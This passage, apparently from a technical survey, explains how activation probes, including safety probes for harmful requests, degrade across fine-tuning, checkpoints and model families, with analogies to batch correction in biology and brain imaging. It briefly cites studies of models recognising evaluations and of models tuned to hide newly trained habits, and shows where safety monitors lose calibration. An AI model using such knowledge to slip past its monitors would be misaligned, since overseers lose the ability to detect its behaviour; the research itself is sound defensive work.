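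Even a paired map does not reliably restore the threshold. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds to their own updates, a Procrustes map (a rotation) and a ridge map (a general matrix fitted by least squares with a penalty on large entries). Neither map reduced AUROC much. But the false-positive rate at the old threshold missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 of 27 with the Procrustes map. A likely reason for the difference is that the ridge map reproduces only the part of the old activation that it can predict, which makes the scores less spread out, while a rotation preserves distances. An engineer who uses either map should therefore reset the threshold afterwards, on benign prompts run through both the new model and the map.

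## Probes across training checkpoints and post-training stages

Before fine-tuning begins, a finished model can usually represent the property that a probe detects, but a checkpoint from the middle of training may not be able to yet. Between two checkpoints, the coordinates of the model's representations can drift, as they do in fine-tuning, while the model is also still learning or forgetting the property. Either change can lower a frozen probe's score.

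Learning can change the best probe direction even when the coordinates haven't drifted. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the means of harmful and harmless texts differ by 1 in the first coordinate only, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best probe is (1, 0), and its AUROC is 0.76. Later the model learns a second cue, and the means now differ by (1, 2). The frozen probe still scores 0.76 because the first coordinate hasn't changed, while a refitted probe uses both coordinates and reaches 0.94. The two probe directions are 63° apart, and someone who measured only that angle might wrongly conclude that the coordinates had rotated.

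### Reading the two scores together

When a probe's score changes on a new checkpoint, researchers can narrow down the reason by testing both the frozen probe and a refitted one on that checkpoint, then comparing both results with the original score on the old checkpoint.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The old direction still works |
| Falls | Holds | A linear classifier can still read the property, but along a different direction |
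| Falls | Falls | A linear classifier can read less of the property; the direction may have moved too |
| Holds | Falls | Probably a bad refit (too few labels, for example), since the refitted probe could have used the old direction |

When the frozen probe's performance falls but the refitted probe's does not, the coordinates may have changed, or the model may have reorganised how it represents the property. Fitting a rotation on neutral texts would help to distinguish these explanations. If the frozen probe then performs as well as the refitted one, a change in coordinates is the better explanation.

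The refitted probe may also improve during training. A frozen probe whose score stays the same may then be missing most of what the model has learned. In the example above, the frozen probe's score never changes, but its retention at the later checkpoint is only 59%.

The clearest case in which both the frozen and the refitted probe got worse is the reinforcement-learning run mentioned earlier, where refitting recovered about half of what the frozen probe had lost. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed a version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through 2,400 steps of training on programming tasks. Each test prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting text, and then asks which task belongs to one of the names. The probe predicts the right task from the activation at the end of the prompt. With ten pairs in the prompt,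 the model's own accuracy fell from 59% to 51%, so the model may have become worse at keeping track of the pairs. The evidence is inconsistent, though, because elsewhere the paper reports no detectable trend in a refitted probe during this training. It also cautions that the gap between the two probes doesn't show how much of the damage is rotation and how much is lost information.

### From base model to chat model

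To turn a base model into an assistant, developers usually start with supervised tuning on example answers. This stage seems to change probe directions far more than the later stages, preference tuning (training on comparisons between answers) and reinforcement learning.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether models distinguish a test from ordinary use. At each stage of Olmo 3's training, they built a mean-difference direction from the same 16 pairs of prompts, which differ only in whether they describe real use or an evaluation. The directions from after supervised tuning, preference tuning and reasoning training had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another (angles under 4°). Their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model (about 44° and 34°).

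These cosines compare directions and don't measure how well a frozen probe performs, and they fit two explanations. If supervised tuning only rotated the class difference by 44°, a frozen probe would keep 72% of its separation under the idealised cosine rule. If tuning instead left the old difference unchanged and added a new part at right angles to it, the total difference would have to grow by only 39% to give the same cosine, and a frozen probe would lose no separation. The probes' AUROC rose after supervised tuning and then levelled off, which gives some support to the second explanation.

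These are plain cosines, so a few very large coordinates could make the later stages look more alike than they are. Heidari and colleagues also read the activation at the last token after applying the chat format, which a base model has not been trained to use. Some of the jump at supervised tuning may therefore come from the format rather than from evaluation awareness.

In the older OLMo 2 7B, the big change also came at supervised tuning. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that, on the name-and-task prompts, a refitted probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised tuning, then stayed flat through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The model's own errors on 400 prompts fell from 194 to 58 at supervised tuning, then to 48 by the end of post-training. The property clearly became easier to decode, whether or not the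 old direction survived, so a frozen probe from the base model would have had to become much more accurate to match the refitted one.

So a probe trained after supervised tuning has a reasonable chance of surviving the later stages, and a better one than a probe trained on the base model. The evidence for this is thin, because it covers only one property in one model family. Also, the brief safety tuning described in the previous section damaged probes in models that had already been through all the usual stages. Reinforcement learning can be disruptive too, as the run on programming tasks showed, though that run started directly from the base model.

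A stable direction doesn't guarantee a stable effect on behaviour. Heidari and colleagues steered each version with its own direction, and a judge model rated from 0 to 3 how clearly the responses showed awareness of being tested. Their abstract reports that the effect grew at every successive stage, which is true for the 7B model. In the 32B model, however, the effect was strongest in the base version, weakened after supervised tuning, and partly recovered after reasoning training. The direction had barely moved between the last three versions, so later layers had apparently changed how they used it.

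### Unrelated facts as a control

One way to separate drift from a real change in the model is to apply the frozen probe to something the training should not have changed. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) does this with fine-tuned versions of one model, but the design would also suit successive checkpoints.

Researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents describing an invented AI system, so that the models would adopt its habits and treat it as real. As a side effect, the models also began to treat other made-up people and companies as real. The usual method is to train the finished chat model directly on the documents. The researchers' alternative, grafting, is to train a LoRA adapter on the base model and then attach it to the chat model.

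To measure the side effect inside the model, they trained logistic probes on the unmodified chat model to tell true statements from false ones about subjects such as cities, numbers and translations. They then froze the probes and used them to score statements about whether people, companies and objects exist. They also scored the unrelated facts again on each modified model to check how well the probes still worked. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four trained behaviours. The percentages are shares of the original separation between classes, converted from AUROC as before.

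| Model | Unrelated facts | Real versus unreal things |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.978 | 0.844 |
| Grafted | 0.949 (81%) | 0.753 (68%) |
| Trained directly | 0.899 (63%) | 0.649 (38%) |

Judged by AUROC alone, the probe seems to have held up well after direct training. Its AUROC fell 8 points on unrelated facts and almost 20 on the question of interest, so most of the second drop looks like a change in what the model believes. The separations suggest that the probe held up less well. If drift cut both separations to 63% of their original size, the model's own distinction between real and unreal things shrank by about 40%, rather than the 62% suggested by the frozen probe.

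Even this correction is rough, because training on documents full of invented facts may have affected how the model represents truth in general. If so, the unrelated facts are not a clean control. The size of the problem also varied by model. In Llama-3.3-70B, direct training lowered the frozen probe's score on real and unreal things only from 0.843 to 0.819.

Later training can also reverse a drop in a frozen probe's performance. After supervised tuning on conversations that taught the Qwen models to hide their new habits, the frozen probe separated real from unreal things with an AUROC of about 0.91, better than on the unmodified model.

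### From one pretraining checkpoint to a later one

The longest test of transfer within a single training run had an encouraging result, but the probe wasn't linear. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to predict whether Olmo 3 7B would answer a given question correctly, using the activations at every layer of the model. They wanted to track a model's abilities during training without running slow benchmarks.

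A probe trained at step 200,000 had an average AUROC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one. A probe trained at step 1,400,000 scored 0.778 on the last checkpoint, so the older probe's margin over chance (0.5) was about 90% of the newer one's. On the final checkpoint of Apertus-8B, another open model, a probe from step 400,000 scored 0.743 and a fresh probe scored 0.786, so the older probe's margin was 85% of the fresh one's.

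Liu and colleagues conclude that the link between activations and correct answers is an invariant property of the architecture. A more modest explanation is that the same questions stay hard across checkpoints. A probe that detected question difficulty would rank questions well at any checkpoint, even if it captured little about the model's current ability.

One of their own experiments suggests this. They added random noise to the weights of the checkpoint from step 800,000, and its average success rate fell from 50% to 29%. The probe trained on the undamaged checkpoint predicted a much smaller fall, from 52% to 46%, but its AUROC dropped only slightly, from 0.789 to 0.760. It could still rank the questions but had largely missed the model's decline, much as a safety probe can keep its AUROC when its threshold is no longer right.

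Linear probes had an average AUROC of only 0.581 at step 800,000, which leaves little to transfer, and the main results include no transfer test for them. The AUROC of a third type of probe, a LoRA add-on, fell from 0.674 at step 200,000 to 0.568 at the last checkpoint. Its adjustments apply to particular weights, and those weights kept changing. The results therefore depend heavily on the type of probe, and the figure of 0.75 is not evidence that a linear direction survives pretraining.

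A test across checkpoints can also mislead if two of the checkpoints contain the same weights. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared the weight files of the Pythia models, a family released with many checkpoints for research on training, and found that some public checkpoints of the 2.8B model had different step numbers but identical weights. A frozen probe would transfer perfectly between two such files. Comparing the files' hashes catches the error in minutes.

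### Readable before it affects the output

Xun used Pythia to ask when a property becomes readable and when it starts to influence what the model does. The study covers six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each, with four kinds of narrow task in which the model has to produce a particular answer. At each checkpoint it took three measurements:

- how well a logistic probe reads the correct answer from the activations;
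- how well the model's own output scores separate right answers from wrong ones;
- whether adding the probe's direction to the activations changes the output more than adding a random direction does.

By step 1,000 of 143,000, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size. The output's AUROC rose much more slowly. In the 12B model it started at 0.524, close to guessing, and reached 0.909 only at the final checkpoint. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it moved the output in the wrong direction. But with a cutoff of two standard deviations, about two of the 48 combinations would show an effect by chance, so these four are only weak evidence that steering has the opposite effect early in training.

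Xun trained a new probe at every checkpoint, so the near-perfect scores show that refitting works but don't show that any one direction lasted. Scores that high in a barely trained model also suggest the probes may be detecting something simple in the prompts' wording. Properties that take more computation develop later. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports that probe accuracy on the name-and-task prompts in Pythia-1.4B rose from 0.261 at the first checkpoint to 0.972 at the last.

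That paper also got steering to work on the same family of models. The researchers moved each activation by half its length, away from the model's answer and towards the answer decoded by the probe. At step 8,000 this lowered the 1.4B model's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%, but at the final step it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. The early failure may have been due more to the probe than to the model. When the researchers used the correct answer as the target at step 8,000, steering corrected 239 of 298 errors, compared with 56 when they used the probe's answer.

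By contrast, Xun's standard push had a length of 1 and never moved the answer score by more than 0.016. Xun also found no response at other strengths, but the papers used different tasks and chose the direction differently. So the general claim that models become readable long before anyone can steer them is too strong. Xun's repeat on two sizes of OLMo 2 gave results in the same direction as the main study, but the effects were smaller and qualified only as "weak" under rules set in advance.

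### Longitudinal ComBat

Brain researchers have a similar problem when they scan the same people for years and the hospital replaces its scanner along the way. A thinner cortex on the later scan may come from ageing or from the new machine. Beer, Tustison and colleagues (2020) extended ComBat to handle this in *Longitudinal ComBat*, which they applied to repeated scans of 663 people in an Alzheimer's study. Their model is

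Y = α + Xβ + η + γ + δε

The new term, η, is each person's baseline, which stays the same across all their scans. X now includes time, so the method can estimate the scanner's shift γ while preserving the expected change with age. In the paper's simulations, the method detected real change over time more often than ordinary ComBat did.

Suppose one person's cortex measures 2.50 and 2.48 mm in two yearly scans on the old scanner, then 2.40 and 2.38 mm in the next two years on the new one. The cortex thins by 0.02 mm a year on either scanner, so ageing explains 0.02 mm of the 0.08 mm drop at the changeover, and the change of scanner explains the other 0.06 mm. This works only if ageing continues at the same pace. With a single scan on each scanner, 2.50 and then 2.40 mm, any split between ageing and scanner would fit. Scans of other people can separate the two effects if some of them stay on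 the old scanner while others move to the new one.

Training checkpoints resemble the single-scan case. If each text is a person and each checkpoint a scanner, every text moves to a new scanner at each time point. Running a text through the same checkpoint twice doesn't help, because the activations are the same apart from tiny numerical differences. The term η also adds little, since every checkpoint can process exactly the same texts.

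The method can still separate a shift that affects all texts from a change in the difference between classes. Suppose the average benign text moves from 0 to 5 on some coordinate and the average harmful text moves from 2 to 8. With equal numbers of each, the common shift is 5.5, and removing it leaves a class difference that has grown from 2 to 3. The model may have learned more about harm, or the update may have stretched the coordinate by a factor of 1.5. Stretching would widen the spread within each class by the same factor, so checking the spread can help distinguish the two. But a rotation that brought in part of the class difference from another coordinate could look just like learning.

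To separate drift from changes tied to the property, a developer could train two branches from one checkpoint for equally long and keep everything relevant to the property out of one branch's data. Changes that appeared in both branches would then be mostly drift. Nutter and colleagues built a pair of this kind to compare behaviour. They trained one copy of the Qwen3-14B base model on a mix of their synthetic documents and ordinary web text, and another on web text alone, replacing each synthetic document with a web text of the same length.

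## Describing inputs by their relation to shared reference samples

When batch and biology coincide completely, as they nearly did in the study of European and Asian cell lines, no statistical adjustment can separate them. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the same material in every batch, because any difference between its readings must come from the measurement.

### Reference materials

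The Quartet Project makes reference samples from the cells of a Chinese father, mother and their identical twin daughters. Different laboratories can analyse RNA, protein and metabolites (small molecules such as sugars) from the same cultured cells.

In *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used these materials to compare seven correction methods. They used one twin as the reference and the other three people as the study subjects, with 15 batches of data for each kind of molecule. In a balanced version, every batch contained samples from all three people. In a confounded version, each batch contained samples from only one person, with five batches per person.

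After ComBat, clustering the combined data grouped the samples perfectly by person in the balanced version, but did no better than chance in the confounded one. If a batch contains only the father's samples, subtracting the batch's average also removes whatever distinguishes the father from everyone else. The best method overall was one of the simplest and worked in both versions. It divides each reading by the reference twin's reading for the same gene in the same batch.

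Suppose one laboratory reads 200 for a gene in the father and 100 in the reference, while another reads 450 in the mother and 300 in the reference. The mother's raw reading is higher, but dividing each reading by its reference gives 2 for the father and 1.5 for the mother, so the gene is a third more active in the father. Dividing by the reference works as long as each laboratory's readings are proportional to the true amounts, because the laboratory's unknown scaling factor cancels. On a log scale, division becomes subtraction, so the method corrects each gene by a shift. ComBat estimates that shift from all the samples in a batch, whereas the ratio method uses the reference alone, so its correction doesn't depend on whose samples share the batch.

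Three reference samples in a run of 96 add about 3.2% to the cost. Yu and colleagues list several limits. Nobody can add a reference to data that already exist. A gene active only in men has no usable denominator when the reference comes from a woman. The method also assumes that the reference stays the same from batch to batch.

*Multi-omics data integration using ratio-based quantitative profiling with Quartet reference materials* reports that ratios removed most of the difference between data from two technologies, microarrays and RNA sequencing, using a separate set of reference samples.

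### Travelling subjects and negative controls

For brain scans, the reference samples are people who travel between sites to be scanned. In *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019) scanned nine healthy men at 12 sites, in 411 sessions, to correct a larger collection of scans from 805 people with and without psychiatric disorders, taken at nine of those sites. Each scan gives 35,778 numbers, one for each pair of 268 brain regions, which measure how closely the two regions' activity is linked. A third of these numbers differed significantly between sites.

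Some of that difference comes from the scanners (measurement bias), and some comes from each hospital seeing different people (sampling bias). Suppose a link averages 0.50 among one site's participants and 0.40 among another's. If the travellers average 0.46 at the first site and 0.40 at the second, the scanners account for 0.06 of the gap, and the remaining 0.04 is a real difference between the two groups. A correction should remove only the 0.06, but ComBat would remove the whole 0.10 without suitable covariates.

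Yamashita and colleagues found that both biases were at least as large as the differences associated with the disorders. Their correction reduced measurement bias by only 29% and raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 40%. A larger and more varied group of travellers than nine men aged 24 to 32 might have given better results. The design is also expensive to extend. *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* used this correction for its main dataset but ComBat for an independent one, presumably because no travellers had visited the independent dataset's sites.

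In 2012, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed proposed a substitute that needs no shared samples. It relies on negative controls, which are genes that the condition under study should not affect. If those genes rise and fall together across samples, the cause is probably the laboratory. The method estimates this shared pattern and removes it from every gene. Yu and colleagues tested two later methods of this type, RUVg and RUVs. Both worked on RNA even when person and batch were confounded, but did less well on metabolites.

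Nutter and colleagues used unrelated facts to check their frozen probes. These facts serve a similar purpose, with texts in place of genes. Choosing a text unrelated to harm is much easier than finding a coordinate unrelated to it.

### Sending the same text through every model

Language models suit this kind of design very well. Every model can receive exactly the same texts, so there is no sampling bias, and running them takes little compute. An engineer can run hundreds of reference texts through a new model, whereas biologists had three vials per batch or nine volunteers.

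The match is inexact because model families split text differently. A word that is one token in Llama may be three in Gemma, so there is no general way to pair activations token by token. Researchers usually compare the activation at the last token or an average over many tokens. Chat models also wrap each prompt in their own formatting, so the last token is often part of the formatting rather than the prompt.

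Changing the prompt's format can hurt a probe more than changing the model. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, then shortened the prompt by dropping the instructions around the question. On the same model, the AUROC of standard probes fell by 0.11 on average. Moving their own type of probe to a different model, with the prompt unchanged, lowered its AUROC by 0.04.

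A deeper problem is that a reference text does not have the same content in every model. A vial of RNA holds the same molecules in every laboratory, so biologists can attribute any difference to the measurement. Two models, however, can interpret the same text differently. One may encode the answer to a trivia question that the other lacks, or represent a veiled threat as a threat while the other represents only its literal meaning. If two models place a reference text differently, the cause may be a difference in their coordinates or in their interpretations, and there is no fixed content to check against to tell which.

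### Relative representations

Applying the ratio method directly to activations would mean comparing each coordinate with its value on a reference text. Activations can be negative or close to zero, so subtraction would make more sense than division. But subtraction would only correct a shift, and each coordinate would still have to mean the same thing in both models.

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, do without the coordinates altogether. They choose a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its similarity to each one. If h is the activation for some text and a₁ to aₖ are the activations for k anchor texts in the same model, the relative representation of the text is

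r = (s(h, a₁), s(h, a₂), …, s(h, aₖ))

where s is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, s(h, a) = h·a / (|h||a|). Whatever the width of the model, r has k numbers, and the seventh always refers to the seventh anchor. A probe trained on r has one weight per anchor, so an engineer can apply it to any model that has processed the same anchors.

If a text has the embedding (3, 4) and two anchors have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the text's cosine similarities to the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. We then change the model in four ways.

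| Change to all activations | Text | Anchors | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Rotation by 90° | (−4, 3) | (0, 1), (−1, 0) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Both coordinates doubled | (6, 8) | (2, 0), (0, 2) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Shift by (5, 0) | (8, 4) | (6, 0), (5, 1) | (0.89, 0.96) |
| First coordinate tripled | (9, 4) | (3, 0), (0, 1) | (0.91, 0.41) |

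The rotation changes every coordinate but no angle. ComBat is almost the reverse, since it can undo the last two changes but not the rotation.

Subtracting the average anchor from every activation before computing the angles easily removes the shift. Moschella and colleagues rely on many networks already centring their activations. Uneven rescaling is harder to remove. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would undo it, but that step depends on the axes, so a rotation would then change the result. Rescaling the centred activations to have equal spread in every direction would cancel any invertible affine map. With 4,096 coordinates, though, this requires more than 4,096 texts, and researchers typically use a few hundred anchors.

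Moschella and colleagues illustrated the idea with two published sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, that different groups had trained on different data. Across about 20,000 shared words, the cosine between a word's two raw vectors averaged 0.01. With 300 randomly chosen words as anchors, the cosine between a word's two relative representations averaged 0.86, and its closest match in the other set was usually the word itself.

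### Moving probes between model families

Bakker and Louizos applied this to language models. Their main method joins a text's activations from all layers into one long vector (131,072 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B) and measures its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor. This avoids having to match the layers of one model to those of another. Rotating each layer's activations separately doesn't change the angles, but layers with larger activations still affect them more.

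They tested three kinds of probe:

- trivia: before the model answers a multiple-choice question, predict either the answer it will choose or the correct answer;
- safety: predict whether another model, Llama Guard 3, will label the model's reply unsafe;
- mathematics: after the first 128 tokens of a solution, predict whether the final answer will be correct.

For trivia and safety they used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For mathematics, where several of those models solved too few problems, they used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model took a turn as the target. They transferred whichever other model's probe worked best on the remaining models. They made this choice without using any labels from the target.

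| What the probe predicts | Standard probe trained on target | Anchored probe trained on target | Anchored probe from another model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the model will choose | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 99% |
| Correct answer | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.896 | 91% |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
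| Correct mathematical solution | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

Bakker and Louizos summarize this as retention of at least 85%, which holds for the average of each kind of task, though BeaverTails alone falls below that. They measure retention by comparing the transferred probe with an anchored probe trained on the target. In mathematics, the transferred probe did as well as a standard probe trained on the target with labels.

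Retention depended on the choice of source, and averaged only 69% on BeaverTails across all possible sources. The losses were also larger at a realistic threshold, with a false-positive rate of 10%. There, anchored probes trained on the target detected 82% of unsafe replies on BeaverTails and 66% on Toxic-chat, while the transferred probes detected 64% and 53%.

A control experiment shows that the anchors were necessary. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, so a standard probe trained on one can run unchanged on the other. On trivia, the average AUROC for this pair was 0.48 with standard probes and 0.94 with anchored ones. Anchored probes that read a single layer transferred about as well as those that read all layers, so joining the layers was not the main reason for the improvement.

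Once anchors replace coordinates, feature j is at least nominally the same in every model, so a correction like ComBat's becomes possible between model families. Bakker and Louizos tried a similar correction on a small nonlinear probe for unsafe replies. When the probe's inputs were standardized with the source model's means and standard deviations, its average AUROC on other models was 0.58 on BeaverTails and 0.63 on Toxic-chat. Using means and standard deviations from the target model's own anchors raised these figures to 0.77 and 0.78. For linear probes, the same change made a difference of only about 0.01.

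### Where transfer between families failed

Probe transfer to Llama-3.2-3B failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes from the other five models predicted the correct answer with an average AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself did well. The model answered only 56% of the two-option questions correctly. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the success of transferred probes was 0.98.

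A likely explanation is that the transferred probes detected the answer the model was about to give rather than the correct one. When a model is accurate, the two are nearly always the same, so training a probe on that model can't distinguish them. Comparing model sizes supports this explanation. A correct-answer probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of 0.68 on its own model but 0.95 on the 70-billion-parameter one. This is hard to explain if the probe had learned to recognize true answers, but expected if it detects the model's choice, since the larger model is usually right. Probes trained on the larger models were close to chance on the smallest.

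The failure on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, needs another explanation. Transferred probes predicted whether its mathematical solutions would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.52, while probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79. Trivia probes transferred to it well, with an average of 0.94 for the correct answer. Bakker and Louizos note that GPT-OSS-20B is the only model in their mathematics test that routes each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks, but they can't isolate that as the cause. The model also reasons before it answers, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text from the opening of another model's solution.

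Safety probes also did worse outside the original six models. On Toxic-chat, they reached 0.88 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.73 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.67 on GPT-OSS-20B. The BeaverTails results are too uncertain to conclude much from, because these newer models gave unsafe replies to only 1% to 5% of the prompts, or roughly two to ten of the 200 test prompts.

Safety probes transferred only slightly better within a model family, where they averaged 0.85, than between families, where they averaged 0.81. The direction of transfer mattered more. Probes transferred well to Mistral-7B but poorly from it. Even with anchors, a BeaverTails probe trained on Mistral-7B scored 0.43 on Llama-3.1-8B.

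Comparing how two models arrange the anchors does not reliably predict such failures without labels. Bakker and Louizos showed that models partly share these arrangements. They hid the identities of 600 anchors and tried to match them across models using only the distances between them. They matched 21% correctly, against 0.16% by chance, but only 5% to 10% between models from different families. A closer match between two models' distances was only weakly related to better probe transfer, and on Toxic-chat there was no relationship. Checking whether a transferred probe works on a particular model therefore still requires some labelled examples from that model.

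### Carrying directions through anchors

Steering requires a vector in the new model's own coordinates, so a list of angles to the anchors is not enough. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, convert a direction into anchor terms and then back into a vector, using 300 anchor prompts from 15 public benchmarks.

1. In each source model, compute the mean-difference direction for a behaviour from 100 positive and 100 negative examples.
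2. Subtract the average anchor activation from every anchor, and scale each result to length 1. These vectors form the rows of a matrix Â.
3. Take the cosine between the direction v and each anchor. With v scaled to length 1, this gives the 300 numbers Âv.
4. Average these lists over the source models to get one list, c.
5. In the new model, run the anchors, build its own matrix Â, and compute Âᵀc. This adds up the new model's anchor vectors, each weighted by its number in c.

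Only the source models need labelled examples for this calculation. But mapping a direction back into a model does not exactly undo mapping it out, as Kim and Han acknowledge. A direction v mapped out of a model and back into the same one becomes ÂᵀÂv, which is tilted towards the directions in which the anchors vary most. If the anchors have four times as much variance along the first axis as along the second, (1, 1) comes back as (4, 1), which is 31° off.

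The tests covered ten behaviours and topics, including refusal, sycophancy, sentiment and mathematics, in five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B). When directions were described by their relation to the shared reference samples, those for the same behaviour had an average cosine of 0.79 among the first four models, but only 0.19 between those four and Gemma. For factual knowledge and science, Gemma's directions had slightly negative cosines with the others. One possible cause is uneven scaling across dimensions, which isn't removed by subtracting the mean and comparing angles.

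For detection, they trained probes on the anchored activations of four models and tested them on the fifth. The average AUROC was 0.95 for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, and 0.74 for Gemma. Some of these tests were easy, such as the toxicity test, which compared toxic comments with news articles that differ from them in much more than toxicity. Excluding Gemma, the averages were lower on harder contrasts, at 0.88 for positive versus negative sentiment and 0.77 for anger versus joy. A probe for harmful requests reached 0.96 on XSTest without having been trained on it, but 0.81 on another benchmark, JailbreakBench.

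Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that gave the best agreement between families, which requires labelled examples from the model being treated as new. The choice of layer probably didn't matter much for detection, because reading every model five eighths of the way through its layers gave almost the same AUROC.

They then steered Mistral with directions built from the other four models. The table gives the change in each measure as the strength went from −5 to +5.

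| Measure | Direction from other models | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, WildJailbreak | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Safe replies, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Safe replies, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

The transferred direction clearly had an effect that a random one did not. It had most of the effect of Mistral's own direction on safety, and a little under half on sentiment and emotion. The transferred directions for gender and racial bias had no consistent effect, but neither did Mistral's own.

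The safety results need careful reading because Kim and Han's "refusal rate" is the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 judged safe, which includes harmless replies that miss the point. Steering at these strengths could well produce such replies. A random push of strength 5, in either direction, cut Mistral's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 64% without steering to about 15%.

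## Carrying a probe to another model family

Anchored probes don't use the model's coordinates. Alternatively, an engineer can keep the old probe and fit a map on anchor texts to translate the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates. Duan used a similar method to repair probes after fine-tuning.

Standard probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B without a translation did no better than chance on trivia. On question sets built from safety data, Bakker and Louizos found that standard probes had an average AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.84 for anchored probes. The standard probes' AUROC on individual tasks ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, and several of these results had standard errors above 0.10, so one encouraging result could easily be luck.

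### The Procrustes rotation

Take the anchor activations in each model and subtract that model's average. Call the results xᵢ in the new model and yᵢ in the old one, where i is the anchor text. The Procrustes problem is to find the rotation R, with reflection allowed, that minimizes

Σ|Rxᵢ − yᵢ|²

Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on R. The problem is then to make Σ yᵢ·Rxᵢ as large as possible.

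The solution uses the matrix M = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ, which records how each coordinate of the old model varies with each coordinate of the new one. Singular value decomposition writes M as USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the new model, and the columns of U are their partners in the old one. The diagonal matrix S holds the singular values, which measure how strongly each pair of directions varies together. The best rotation is

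R = UVᵀ

The sum Σ yᵢ·Rxᵢ equals the trace (the total of the diagonal entries) of the product S(VᵀRᵀU). The matrix VᵀRᵀU is a rotation, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the sum can't exceed the total of the singular values. Setting R to UVᵀ turns VᵀRᵀU into the identity matrix, so the sum reaches that limit.

For example, suppose four anchors are at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the new model, and at (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in the old one. The singular values are 8 and 2, because the first coordinate of the new model varies more than the second. Procrustes keeps the pairing of directions but replaces both singular values with 1. The result is a quarter turn that matches all four anchors exactly.

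As with ComBat, the engineer can build the correction into the probe, here by replacing the weights w with Rᵀw. This formula works for any matrix R, not just a rotation.

If the two models differ in width, the same decomposition gives a map that preserves lengths and angles within the directions it uses. The number of anchors also limits the map. After centring, 600 anchors span at most 599 directions, so a probe with thousands of coordinates loses any weight outside those directions.

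### Hyperalignment and drifting electrodes

ComBat needs features that already correspond, which brain scans lack at a fine scale. Warping scans to a template aligns the regions, but the pattern of activity within a region still differs from person to person. In 2011 Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment to deal with this. Volunteers watched the same film in a scanner, and Procrustes rotations matched their responses moment by moment to bring them into common coordinates. A classifier trained on other people's rotated scans could then recognize what kind of object someone was looking at about as well as one trained on that person's own scans. It did much worse with anatomical alignment alone.

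Brain–computer interfaces offer a closer parallel to a frozen probe. Electrodes in the motor cortex record neurons, and a decoder turns the recordings into cursor movements. Over time the electrodes shift or lose contact with particular neurons, and the decoder stops working. In experiments with monkeys, Degenhart and colleagues (2020) kept the decoder fixed and corrected its inputs. They summarized the recordings by a few patterns in which neurons vary together, then used a Procrustes rotation to line up the new patterns with the original ones. This restored good control without labels, which here would be where the animal was trying to move the cursor.

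Their anchors were electrodes rather than stimuli, because some electrodes still gave stable signals and could link the new recordings to the old. Two model families share no coordinates, so shared texts have to serve as the anchors, as the film did for Haxby's volunteers.

### Six models and thirty pairs

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tested Procrustes maps on two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each model served as both source and target, giving 30 ordered pairs, 26 of them between families. The anchors were 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia. The probes read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, three fifths of the way through the model's layers.

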